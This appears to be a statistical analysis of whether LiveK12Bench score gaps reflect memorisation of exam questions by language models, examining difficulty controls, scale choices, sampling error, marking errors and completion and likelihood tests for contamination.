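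GPT-5's gap can therefore be used to estimate how much easier the June papers were. Subtracting it from Qwen3-VL-8B's gap leaves 7.0 − 4.7 = 2.3 points that might come from memorisation. For Kimi K2.5, it leaves only 0.2 points. The next table shows what remains of Qwen3-VL-8B's gap in each subject after subtracting either GPT-5's gap or Gemini 3 Pro's.

| Measure of difficulty | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | Mean |
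|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +2.4 | +2.0 | −1.2 | +6.1 | +2.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +5.0 | +4.7 | −0.1 | +3.3 | +3.2 |

Neither measure leaves a remainder in chemistry. With GPT-5, about two-thirds of the remainder comes from biology, but with Gemini 3 Pro, most of it comes from mathematics and physics. The two models' mean gaps differ by only about one point, but their gaps in every subject except chemistry differ by 2.6 to 2.8 points. Since two models that should have seen neither set can differ that much in a single subject, a remainder of 2 or 3 points is weak evidence of memorisation.

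The training data for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro may still include some of the June questions, because developers can add material from after the cutoff during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. OpenAI dates the first version of GPT-5 to 7 August 2025, ten months after the stated cutoff and about two months after the gaokao. Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025. Google DeepMind says the model's later training data included instruction examples, reinforcement learning data and human preferences, but gives no dates for them.

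If June questions did enter these models' training data, part of their gain would come from memorisation, and easier papers would explain less of Qwen3-VL-8B's gap. There were about three more months for the questions to enter Gemini 3 Pro's training data than GPT-5's, yet Gemini 3 Pro has the smaller gap of the two. This is a slight reason to doubt that late training data explain much of the gap for either model.

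### Harder questions cost the small model more

Subtracting GPT-5's gap also assumes that an easier paper helps both models equally. LiveK12Bench's 2026 questions provide a test of this assumption without older papers. Wang and colleagues selected about 50 questions per subject that tend to draw models into very long or circular reasoning and usually carry more points. The models below all came out before the March 2026 papers, so none of them can have trained on these questions in their new form.

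The table compares accuracy on these harder questions with accuracy on the full March 2026 set. Both columns are percentages, with the four subjects weighted equally.

| Model | March 2026 set | Harder questions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.1 | 61.7 | 9.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 82.6 | 71.9 | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.8 | 71.4 | 11.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.2 | 74.5 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 79.9 | 68.4 | 11.5 |
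| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.8 | 67.0 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.9 | 54.5 | 16.4 |

Qwen3-VL-8B and GPT-5 are almost equally accurate on the full set, but Qwen3-VL-8B loses about 1.7 times as many points as GPT-5 on the harder questions. Within the Qwen3-VL family, smaller models also lose more points. A change in difficulty can therefore produce the pattern across model sizes described in the original claim, even when no model has seen the questions.

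If an easier paper raised GPT-5's score by 4.7 points and helped Qwen3-VL-8B 1.7 times as much, Qwen3-VL-8B would gain about 8 points, more than its whole gap of 7.0. This estimate is rough because it applies a ratio calculated from accuracy to a gap in exam scores. The difference between the models is even larger on the exam score itself, where the harder questions lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score by 12.7 points and GPT-5's by 2.7.

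The harder questions are also an unusual selection, and the June and March papers may differ in another way. Lighter models don't always lose more accuracy, either. GPT-5-mini's accuracy drops further than GPT-5's, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash lose less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. Still, the results give good reason to doubt that subtracting GPT-5's gap removes the whole effect of difficulty from Qwen3-VL-8B's score.

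A small model from before June 2025 would be a better control. Qwen2.5-VL-7B came out in January 2025, so it cannot have trained on the new questions in either set. It is from the same developer as Qwen3-VL-8B and about the same size. If it also scored around 7 points higher on the June papers, memorisation would not be needed to explain Qwen3-VL-8B's gap. If it scored only 2 or 3 points higher, memorisation would be much more plausible. Wang and colleagues would have to run this test or release the June questions.

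### Human results as a control

Student results can also show whether one exam paper was easier than another. *MathArena* (2025), a study of language models on recent mathematics competitions, compares the 2024 and 2025 papers of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high school students, by matching students of the same rank in each year. If the student at a given rank scored 60 per cent in 2024 and 50 per cent in 2025, a model that scored 50 per cent on the 2025 paper should score about 60 per cent on the 2024 paper. If it scored 75 per cent, the other 15 points would need another explanation.

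Many models did better on the 2024 paper than the student results predicted, often by 10 to 20 per cent. *MathArena* interprets this as a sign of contamination. The gap is stronger evidence than one not adjusted for student results, because a generally easier paper should have helped the students too. The adjustment assumes that the students in the two years were equally able and that people and models find the same questions hard.

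The Polish agriculture and forestry exams cast doubt on the assumption that papers that are easier for people are also easier for models. Human results improved over the years, while all three models scored lower on newer papers. Taken at face value, the human results suggest that the papers were getting easier, in which case the models' lower scores must have another cause. The models may have seen fewer of the newer questions in training, or the newer papers may have covered more specialised topics. The human improvement could also come from better teaching or a change in who took the exams.

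The human scores are weak evidence because Ciesiółka and Graliński took them from an unofficial education website, and they warn that its exams may not fully match the questions they gave the models. Model scores followed human scores on only some of the other Polish exams. On the high school exams, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's scores rose and fell with the human ones. On the eighth-grade exams, human scores rose between 2020 and 2022 while the models' scores fell. On the arts exams, the two best models stayed above 80 per cent even when human scores fell below 65 per cent.

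Human results would be even harder to use for LiveK12Bench. Final-year pupils who sat an exam in June 2025 had finished revising, while those who sat a mock in March 2026 still had months left to revise, so the June pupils could have scored higher even on an equally hard paper. Competitions held at the same time each year, such as the AIME, largely avoid this problem.

### Does a drop after the cutoff show contamination?

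Whether scores drop after a model's cutoff can depend on how researchers write the questions. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Test of Time* by writing two kinds of questions from the same research papers. They collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers from May 2023 to June 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote multi-step reasoning questions from 1,098 of these papers, and 1,643 questions passed the checks.

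The researchers tested eight models, two each from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Meta, with cutoffs between October 2023 and January 2025. On average, the models' accuracy was 2.2 points higher on questions from papers after their cutoffs, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.6 to 3.8. It should have been lower if the models had benefited from seeing the older papers in training. All eight scored higher on the later papers in physics, while in mathematics six scored higher and two scored lower.

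Zhang and colleagues then blanked out important words in the papers' summaries and asked models to fill them in. A language model graded the answers. On 400 of the same papers, the three models they tested scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower on papers published after their cutoffs. On papers from an earlier study, accuracy fell by 3.8 points for GPT-4o-mini, 5.3 for Llama 3.1 405B and 3.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Accuracy can therefore drop on questions that keep the original wording even when it doesn't drop on new questions from the same source.

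Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in programming. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse on problems from after their cutoffs in LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated programming problems. When the researchers had o4-mini change the names, settings and test values in 400 of these problems but keep the method of solution, the models no longer showed a clear drop.

The result was less complete for multiple-choice questions about events from Wikipedia, where rewording did not always remove the drop in scores after a model's cutoff. GPT-4o-mini scored 7.6 points lower after its cutoff on the original questions and 5.0 points lower on the reworded ones. GPT-4 went from a drop of 1.0 point on the original questions to a rise of 2.8 points on the reworded ones.

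To look for a cause, Zhang and colleagues took 40 papers from the published training data of OLMo 2 7B and wrote one fill-in question and one reasoning question for each. They then ranked a sample of 10,000 training documents using influence functions, which estimate how much each document affects a particular answer.

The source paper ranked first for 77.5 per cent of the fill-in questions and 17.5 per cent of the reasoning questions. It was in the top three for all the fill-in questions but only a quarter of the reasoning questions. So a model can show little sign of having trained on a document when the question uses different wording. Forty papers are a small sample, but the difference is large.

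These findings don't discredit the gaps in LiveK12Bench, which uses questions in their original wording, the form in which memorisation is most likely to help. They do show that the absence of a gap is poor evidence that a model hasn't seen the material, and that scores can shift over time for reasons other than memorisation.

Zhang and colleagues cannot fully explain why accuracy rose after the cutoffs. They suggest that newer papers may include more trivial results, which lead to easier questions. The 2.2-point rise is about as large as the 2.3 points that remain of Qwen3-VL-8B's gap after subtracting GPT-5's. It occurred even though the researchers drew about the same number of questions from every month and wrote them all the same way. LiveK12Bench's two sets come from school papers by many different examiners, so a shift of that size would not be surprising there. *Test of Time* cannot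 show whether such shifts affect small models more, because the open models whose scores it compares before and after their cutoffs all have at least 70 billion parameters.

### Old questions in new papers

A new exam can also contain old questions. Students sat the 30 problems of AIME 2025 in two halves, on 6 and 12 February 2025. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language models to act as agents, notes that such a recent exam can reduce the risk of contamination for models with earlier cutoffs. But a web search reported in *MathArena* found 8 of the 30 problems online in a similar form, so a model whose training ended in 2024 could have seen more than a quarter of the exam in that form.

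Recycled questions make the old-new gap smaller. Suppose a model recalls recycled questions in the new paper as well as it recalls questions in the old one. If a share r of the new paper is recycled, then:

measured gap = (1 − r) × gap without recycled questions

With 8 recycled problems out of 30, a gap of 10 points would shrink to about 7.3. The difference in gap between a small and a large model would shrink in the same proportion, so recycling alone would not create a false pattern by model size. But models may recall recycled questions better than ones from a recent exam, because older questions have had more time to spread across the web. In that case the gap could disappear or reverse. The advantage *MathArena* found on the 2024 AIME paper may therefore understate the effect of memorisation.

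Recycled questions also complicate using GPT-5 to measure difficulty. GPT-5's main training data cannot include exams from June 2025, but it can include older questions that examiners reused in those exams. If the June papers contained more reused questions than the March ones, GPT-5 could have gained from memorisation despite its cutoff. Part of its 4.7 points would then reflect recall, and subtracting all 4.7 from Qwen3-VL-8B's gap would remove too much.

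Reusing questions seems common in at least some school systems. Ciesiółka and Graliński removed about 30 per cent of the Polish questions they had extracted, mostly because they were duplicates. Wang and colleagues also removed duplicates when they built LiveK12Bench, but they don't report comparing the new papers with older ones. They could search for every June and March question on web pages from before October 2024 and leave out those with a close match. If GPT-5 still scored nearly 5 points higher on the remaining June questions, reuse would be unlikely to explain the gap, and easier papers would be a more likely explanation.

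## Does the size pattern survive a change of scale and the sampling error?

The size pattern mostly disappears when the gaps are measured on another scale. In LiveK12Bench, Qwen3-VL-8B has the largest old-new gap of the five models in points, but only the third largest as a share of the marks each model still had to gain, or in log-odds. On both of those scales, Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, has the largest gap. Even in points, the difference between Qwen3-VL-8B's gap and each other model's gap is within the sampling error.

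### The same gaps on three scales

In mathematics, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.0 on the March 2026 papers and Gemini 3 Pro scored 90.3. Even with perfect scores on the June 2025 papers, their gaps would have been 10.0 and 9.7 points, smaller than Qwen3-VL-8B's gap of 10.3.

Two other scales account for this limit. The first divides the gap by the headroom, which is 100 minus the score on the newer papers. The second converts each score, written as a fraction p, to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and subtracts the newer value from the older. A rise from 90 to 95 is larger on this second scale than a rise from 50 to 55.

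Here are both calculations for mathematics:

| | Qwen3-VL-8B | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Newer → older score | 77.2 → 87.5 | 87.8 → 95.9 |
| Gap in points | 10.3 | 8.1 |
| Headroom | 100 − 77.2 = 22.8 | 100 − 87.8 = 12.2 |
| Share of headroom | 10.3 ÷ 22.8 = 45% | 8.1 ÷ 12.2 = 66% |
| Log-odds, older − newer | 1.95 − 1.22 = 0.73 | 3.15 − 1.97 = 1.18 |

Qwen3-VL-8B gained more points, but Kimi K2.5 gained two-thirds of the marks it had been missing and Qwen3-VL-8B less than half.

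The next table covers all five models. Wang and colleagues published only the gaps in points; the other columns are new calculations from their scores. The headroom column shows each model's mean gap divided by its mean headroom.

| | Mean gap in points | Share of headroom | Log-odds: maths | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | Mean log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.0 | 15% | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
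| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.7 | 23% | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5 | 4.7 | 13% | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.9 | 24% | 1.18 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 7.0 | 15% | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

In mathematics, Qwen3-VL-8B has the largest gap in points but the smallest in log-odds. Biology is the only subject where its gap is still the largest in log-odds, narrowly ahead of Gemini 3 Pro's. Leaving out mathematics, where the scores are closest to 100, doesn't restore its lead, since its mean gap over the other three subjects is 0.24, against 0.25 for Kimi K2.5.

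### When each scale is appropriate

Points are the right scale for judging how far a score on old papers might overstate a score on new ones. On that scale, Qwen3-VL-8B has the largest drop of the five models from old papers to new.

The share of headroom is better for comparing how much the models recall because, under the earlier recall formula, it equals the chance that a model recalls an answer it can't work out. That chance is about 15 per cent for Qwen3-VL-8B and 24 per cent for Kimi K2.5. Both figures are too high if the older papers were also easier.

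Log-odds are suited to comparing results on questions of different difficulty. In the Rasch model, a standard model of test results, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the candidate's ability minus the question's difficulty, so making every question easier by the same amount raises the log-odds equally for all candidates. The harder March 2026 questions in LiveK12Bench allow a rough check. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell by 16.4 points on them, the largest drop among the seven models compared earlier. In log-odds, its drop was 0.71, which is within the range of 0.61 to 0.76 for five of the other models, while GPT-5's was 0.42.

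GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, whose stated training cutoffs precede both sets of papers, have an average gap of 0.35 in log-odds, compared with 0.36 for Qwen3-VL-8B. If the 0.35 average measures how much easier the June papers were, memorisation explains almost none of Qwen3-VL-8B's gap.

This result is approximate because the exam score, which includes partial credit and deductions for faulty reasoning, isn't a true probability of a correct answer. Log-odds also magnify small changes in scores near 100. If Kimi K2.5 had scored one point lower on the June mathematics papers, its mean gap would have been 0.43 instead of 0.48. Its first place is not secure, but Qwen3-VL-8B doesn't stand out either way.

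### How large is the sampling error?

Another selection of exam questions from the same months would have given different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error, the typical size of this random variation, for questions marked right or wrong:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. If the June set has the same mix of subjects as the whole benchmark, its 358 questions include about 131 in mathematics, 67 in physics, 90 in chemistry and 70 in biology. For Qwen3-VL-8B's biology score of 53.4, the standard error is then √(0.534 × 0.466 ÷ 70) = 0.060, or 6 points. The model's biology gap, which contributes much of its lead, is only 7.9 points.

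Averaging the four subjects reduces the standard error of the June score to about 2.6 points. The March score also has sampling error, but Wang and colleagues don't say how many questions the March set contains. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of Qwen3-VL-8B's mean gap would be 3.0 points, and with 2,000 it would be 2.8. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the 7.0-point gap would run from about 1 to 13 points.

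The true error could be somewhat smaller, because partial credit tends to reduce it, or somewhat larger, because long questions carry more weight. If written questions carry 12 points on average and the others 5, the weighting makes 358 questions about as informative as 300 equally weighted ones.

### Comparing models that answered the same questions

The claim about size depends on the difference between two models' gaps. Some of the error cancels in that difference, because both models answered the same questions. An unusually easy set of genetics questions, for example, would raise both biology scores. Miller gives a formula for such paired comparisons:

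error of the difference = √(A² + B² − 2rAB)

A and B are the two models' standard errors, and r is the correlation between their results. Kimi K2.5's gap has a standard error of about 2.4 points. It differs from Qwen3-VL-8B's gap by 2 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 2.8 points if the correlation is 0.5. The largest of the four differences, from Claude Opus 4.6, is 4 points, or 1.4 standard errors.

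The correlation is a reasonable assumption. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, examined more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the error in the difference between two models' scores is usually about as large as the error in one model's score. For two equally good models, that corresponds to a correlation of 0.5.

With an error of 2.8 points, a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference in gaps only if the true difference is at least about 8 points. Detecting a 3-point difference with the same chance would take roughly seven times as many questions in each set.

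Looking for the largest gap among several models raises the risk of a false result because it involves many comparisons, and five models make ten pairs. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six text-only models of about 7 billion parameters on 1,497 questions. Five of the 15 pairwise differences were statistically significant when tested separately, but only three were after a correction for the number of tests.

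If the five models in LiveK12Bench differed only by chance, the one small model would still come first about one time in five. The chance is slightly higher than that because scores near 50 vary more than scores near 90.

Measured in points, Qwen3-VL-8B also led in three of the four subjects. This would happen only about 3 per cent of the time if every model were equally likely to lead each subject, so chance is a poor explanation for the whole ranking. The choice of scale explains it better, because Qwen3-VL-8B led in no subject when measured by share of headroom and in only one when measured in log-odds.

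The 20 positive gaps are also weaker evidence than they seem, because all five models answered the same questions. A lucky selection of questions in one subject would produce five positive gaps at once. The 20 gaps are therefore closer to four coin tosses, one per subject, than to 20, and four tosses all come up heads one time in 16.

### What a paired bootstrap would add

A paired bootstrap would replace the assumed correlation with the models' actual results. Researchers would draw 358 questions at random from the June set, allowing repeats, and use the same draw for every model. They would do the same with the March set, recalculate the five gaps, and repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95 per cent of the differences between two models' gaps would give a confidence interval, and the share of repetitions in which Qwen3-VL-8B came first would show how stable its rank is.

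The draws should consist of whole exam papers, because questions by the same examiner may be similar in style and difficulty, which can increase the sampling error. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) found that scores on 100 arithmetic problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when all 100 came from ten templates.

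Questions on an exam paper are much less alike than versions of one template. Qiu's results for programming tasks grouped by software project may be a closer comparison, with a correlation of about 0.04 within a group. LiveK12Bench has about ten questions per paper, so that correlation would raise the standard error from 3.0 to about 3.5 points.

At that rate, the June set would contain only about 34 papers, or eight or nine per subject. A bootstrap works poorly with so few. Qiu found that 95 per cent intervals based on ten templates contained the true score only 85 per cent of the time.

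Asking each model the same questions several times would reduce another source of error, since a model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Sida Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, on which two models must differ by about 11 points to be distinguishable without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points if researchers also average many answers to each problem. Averaging can't remove the error that comes from having different questions in June and March.

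Outsiders can't run the bootstrap at present because Wang and colleagues' public release leaves out the folder where the code saves each model's answers. The June questions are also missing.

### Scores close to guessing

The small models tested on the Indian engineering exam score so low that some differences can't show. This floor effect is the opposite of the problem with LiveK12Bench's mathematics papers. In Mukherjee and Ghosh's data, random guessing scores 8.2 per cent on the 2019 to 2024 papers and 9.3 per cent on the 2025 paper, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 10.6 and 12.4 per cent.

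If a model solves a share c of the questions and guesses the rest with success rate g, its score is c + (1 − c)g. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, c is then only 2.7 per cent on the older papers and 3.4 per cent on the newer one. A harder paper could therefore lower the model's score by at most about 3 points.

The floor does not hide recall in the same way. If Qwen2.5-VL-7B had recalled the answers to a tenth of the older questions it couldn't solve, its score on those papers would have been about 9 points higher. Its low score is reasonable evidence that it didn't have that much usable memory of the exam, but it can't show how a more capable small model would behave.

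Mukherjee and Ghosh also tested Granite Vision 3.2, a model with 2 billion parameters, but left it out because its accuracy varied from 5.88 to 29.41 per cent between trials. Those figures equal one and five correct answers out of 17, so the trials may have used only 17 or 34 questions, in which case swings of that size would be ordinary sampling error.

The choice of scale matters for the strong models too. Llama 4 Maverick's gap is larger than GPT-5's in points but slightly smaller in log-odds (0.33 against 0.36).

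The error margins that Mukherjee and Ghosh give for these scores cover only the variation between ten runs on the same questions. The 190 questions from 2025 are roughly 95 problems in two languages, so choosing different problems could change a score by several more points.

### Could the marking create a gap?

Language models marked the reasoning in LiveK12Bench, so the marks contain some error. On a sample of 200 solutions, a judge agreed with its own earlier verdict 91.7 per cent of the time, and different judges agreed with each other 84.3 per cent of the time. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that ordinary standard errors miss the effects of which judge is used and how its instructions are worded. In Messing's examples from safety and political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53 to 70 per cent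 smaller than those that included these effects.

A judge that is equally strict on both sets is less of a problem, because much of its bias cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. To create a gap, the judges would have to treat the June and March solutions differently, and the difference would have to be large. Each reasoning error in a correct answer lowers the score by 1.5 points, and the average question is worth 6 or 7 points. Qwen3-VL-8B's gap of 7.9 percentage points in biology would therefore require about one extra error on every third question.

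Mistakes in the published tables are a more concrete concern. Wang and colleagues give Qwen3-VL-32B a chemistry exam score of 76.2 and a process score of 44.8. Since the exam score is the average of the process and outcome scores, the outcome score would have to be 107.6, which is above the maximum of 100.

On the questions chosen to expose faulty reasoning, the main results list 71 misread conditions for the 32B model and 47 for the 8B model. The appendix lists 42 for the 32B model and 64 for the 8B model, so one table has probably switched the two. This mismatch doesn't directly affect the five models' gaps, but similar mistakes in those scores could change a ranking that depends on 2 points.

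Answer extraction can also affect a score. Under LiveK12Bench's instructions, models must put each final answer in a marked box, with a separate box for each part of a question. A small model that often omits a box would score higher on a set with fewer multi-part questions, even if it solved just as many problems.

Mukherjee and Ghosh describe a similar case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro lost a mark for answering 0.162 instead of 0.16. Rounding is unlikely to explain the gaps in their data, because numerical questions make up about 44 per cent of the 2025 paper and 45 per cent of the earlier ones.

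Limits on answer length are another possible cause. In one LiveK12Bench example, GPT-5 solves the first part of a geometry problem but runs out of time on the second. If the March questions needed longer answers, such limits could lower scores on them. But on the benchmark's hardest long questions, halving the limit reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy only from 54.5 to 54.0 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 5.1 points and Gemini 3 Flash lost 13.2. Length limits are therefore unlikely to explain the small model's larger gap.

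### A regression that would test the claim

A regression on individual answers could separate size from the other causes better than a comparison of average scores. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023), the study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by Roberts and colleagues, took an early step in this direction. It related the models' success on programming problems to difficulty, separately for problems from before and after the training cutoff. Testing the claim about size requires more models and an additional term:

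log-odds of a correct answer = ability − difficulty + β × exposure + γ × exposure × log(size)

Each model has its own ability, and each question has its own difficulty. Exposure is 1 if the question could have been in that model's training data and 0 otherwise. If log(size) is measured from the average model, β is the benefit of exposure for a model of average size, and γ is how much that benefit changes with size. A clearly negative γ would support the claim that smaller models benefit more.

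The same question must be old for some models and new for others, or the regression can't tell exposure from difficulty. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* includes a dataset of 12 text-only models in which nine of the 11 tests fail this condition, because no model predates them. The Qwen families would work better for the Chinese exam papers. Qwen2.5-VL came out before June 2025 and Qwen3-VL afterwards, and both include small and large versions. The March 2026 questions, which are new to both families, would help to measure ability.

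The regression should also let the benefit of exposure vary between developers and between individual models. Otherwise thousands of answers from one unusual small model could make γ look precise, even though the evidence about size came from only that model. Mandujano Reyes recommends including both the individual question and its group, here the exam paper. For mixture-of-experts models, researchers could measure size first by total parameters and then by active parameters. They would have to leave out closed models of unknown size when estimating γ.

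Even this regression depends on the choice of scale. Suppose two models each have a 20 per cent chance of recalling an answer they can't work out. A weak model's score would rise from 50 to 60, a gain of 0.41 in log-odds, while a strong model's would rise from 90 to 92, a gain of 0.25. If the weak model is the smaller one, γ would be negative even though both recall equally well.

A second version of the regression could avoid this by using the logarithm of the chance of a wrong answer. Exposure would lower that chance by a fifth for both models. If smaller models still benefited more, that would be much better evidence that they recall more.

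The closest existing evidence goes against the size pattern. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* compared 47 text-only models on original and equivalent questions from four tests. Only three of the 188 combinations of model and test showed an unusual advantage on the original questions over both reworded and newly written ones. The models were Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B-Chat and Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, which have 34 to 110 billion parameters. The method can miss advantages below about 3 to 5 percentage points, so it doesn't rule out a small effect in smaller models.

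## Can the model recite the question, or answer it without the picture?

Larger language models can recite more leaked mathematics problems than smaller ones. In two studies, researchers gave Qwen3 models the first part of a well-known problem, and the larger models reproduced the rest word for word more often. This agrees with the experiments in which researchers planted test questions in training data. There is much less evidence on multimodal models, and none of it compares small and large models from one family on exam papers.

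These tests check the model itself for signs that it has seen the questions, so they don't depend on whether an older exam paper was easier. But a model can pass or fail them for reasons other than prior exposure.

### Finishing a problem from its opening words

A completion test gives a model the start of a question and lets it continue. If the model writes the exact original ending, including details it could not have inferred, it has almost certainly seen the text before.

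Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, ran this test on MATH-500, a widely used selection of 500 problems from the MATH competition set. They cut off each problem after 40, 60 or 80 per cent of its length and counted how often a model reproduced the missing part exactly. One problem asks for how many integers n greater than 1 the number 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. When the condition about 2²⁴ was cut off, Qwen2.5-7B restored it and correctly answered 7, while Llama 3.1 8B wrote a different problem.

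The table shows the percentage of problem endings that three models reproduced when given the first 60 per cent of each problem. The May 2025 version of LiveMathBench has 100 newer problems.

| | MATH-500 | LiveMathBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8 | 0 |

The zeros show that the Qwen models weren't simply good at guessing how a problem ends. Short endings are easier to guess, and when given 80 per cent of the text, all three models completed 4 or 5 per cent of the new problems.

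All three models are about the same size, so their training data probably explains most of the difference. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the version specialised in mathematics, completed over two and a half times as many problems as the general model.

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same test on more sizes of Qwen3. The next table combines the results of the two studies, again with 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem as the prompt. Post-trained models are base models after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

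| Endings reproduced (%) | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base models, Tu and colleagues | 6.4 | 10.2 | 18.8 | 29.6 | 39.8 |
| Base models, Wu and colleagues | – | – | 21.8 | 32.0 | 43.6 |
| Post-trained models, Wu and colleagues | – | – | 5.2 | 5.8 | 7.4 |

Among the base models, each larger model recites more. Better guessing probably doesn't explain this, because none of the three base models that Wu and colleagues tested completed any problem from LiveMathBench or AIME 2025 at this length. The models learned the recited problems from ordinary training data, so the result extends the findings of the planting experiments to problems that leaked naturally and to models as large as Qwen3-VL-8B's language model.

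From the 4B to the 14B base model, the share of problem endings recited doubled, but accuracy on the complete problems rose only from 68 to 74 per cent. The models could probably solve many of the recited problems without having memorised them.

### Answers to incomplete problems

Both groups also checked whether the model's continuation contained the correct answer. When Tu and colleagues gave the models 60 per cent of each problem, the share of correct answers rose from 14.4 per cent for the 0.6B model to 44.8 per cent for the 14B model. It reached 51.4 per cent for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with only about 3 billion active parameters. This fits the idea that total parameters matter more than active ones for storing text, although Qwen3-30B-A3B may also be better at mathematics.

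Answering an incomplete problem correctly is weaker evidence of memorisation than reciting its missing text exactly, because a model may guess roughly how the problem ends and then solve it. The fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B answered 15 per cent of the incomplete MATH-500 problems correctly. The base version answered 2.4 per cent correctly, but this does not show that its training data excluded the problems, because it answered only 1.6 per cent correctly when given the complete problems under the same conditions.

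### Why a failed recitation proves little

The post-trained Qwen3-8B reproduced 5.8 per cent of the endings, compared with 32 per cent for its base version. The model may have lost some of the text during post-training. But post-training also teaches a model to respond to requests instead of continuing documents, so it may still retain text that it no longer reproduces.

The form of the prompt matters too. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6 per cent of the incomplete problems correctly when Wu and colleagues presented them as plain text, but only 20.2 per cent when they put the same problems into the model's official chat format.

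Qwen3-VL-8B is also a post-trained model. If it could complete questions from June 2025, that would be strong evidence of exposure to them, but if it couldn't, it might still have been exposed.

Later training can also make a model more likely to give answers it has memorised. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with rewards assigned at random, and its MATH-500 score still rose noticeably. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Wu and colleagues conclude that the random rewards had helped the model retrieve memorised answers.

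Much of that rise may have come simply from the model adapting to the chat format. Before any of this training, it scored 50.6 per cent on MATH-500 in that format and 72.2 per cent without it. Either way, reinforcement learning can raise a score on an old test without making the model better at new problems.

### A completion test with pictures

In *KMMMU*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2026) ran a completion test on multimodal exam questions. Their 3,466 illustrated questions come from Korean civil service exams, technical qualifications, public-sector recruitment tests and academic Olympiads. They gave three closed models the picture and the first 35 per cent of each question, using only questions longer than 150 tokens because shorter ones often open with generic instructions. In a second run they added the exam's name and year, in case that prompted recall. Another language model rated how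 faithfully each continuation matched the original, from 0 to 100.

Gemini 3 Flash's average ratings ranged from 6.5 to 18.6, depending on the exam and the prompt. Adding the name and year raised its rating on the technical qualifications from 15.7 to 18.6 but lowered it on the recruitment tests from 10.1 to 6.5. Gemini 3 Pro refused to continue in 79 to 100 per cent of cases and GPT-5-mini in 95 to 100 per cent. Both had average ratings of about 2 or less.

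Lee and colleagues see no strong evidence that simple memorisation of the questions drives the models' scores. That fairly describes the results, but the test had little chance of finding such evidence. When a model refuses, we can't tell whether it could have recited the question. The question openings in the prompts were also short. Given 40 per cent of a MATH-500 problem, the post-trained Qwen3 models reproduced less than 1 per cent of the endings, even though their base versions had clearly seen many of the problems.

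The way Lee and colleagues chose the questions makes recall even harder to find. They started with 68,214 questions and discarded every one that any of four models answered correctly. Two of the four were Gemini 2.5 Flash and its lighter version, Flash-Lite. This probably removed any question whose answer those models had memorised, so memorised answers should be unusually rare in the remaining set, at least for Google's models.

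### Is the text unusually predictable?

A likelihood test measures the probability a model assigns to the text of a question or answer, without requiring the model to recite anything. It assumes that the model will assign higher probability to text from its training data. Open models are the easiest to test this way because researchers can access their probabilities.

One such measure, Min-K%++, scores each token by comparing the probability the model gave it with the average and spread of the model's predictions at that point. It then averages the lowest scores, which in the study described here were the bottom 20 per cent. A high average means that even the least expected parts of the text were fairly predictable to the model.

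*Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* compared four open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. It flagged a question for a model if the model's score differed greatly from the median score of the other three. On SLAKE-En, a set of 1,061 questions about medical images, it flagged about 24 per cent of the questions for both CheXagent-8b and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which, taken alone, would suggest heavy contamination.

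The study then added BLIP-2, a general model from 2023 with no documented training on medical question sets. In this larger group of models, the test flagged about 20 per cent of the questions for BLIP-2, almost the same share as for the two suspected models. The same 25 questions ranked as most suspicious for all three.

The study explains this false alarm with a simple model of the score:

score = g × e + b + d

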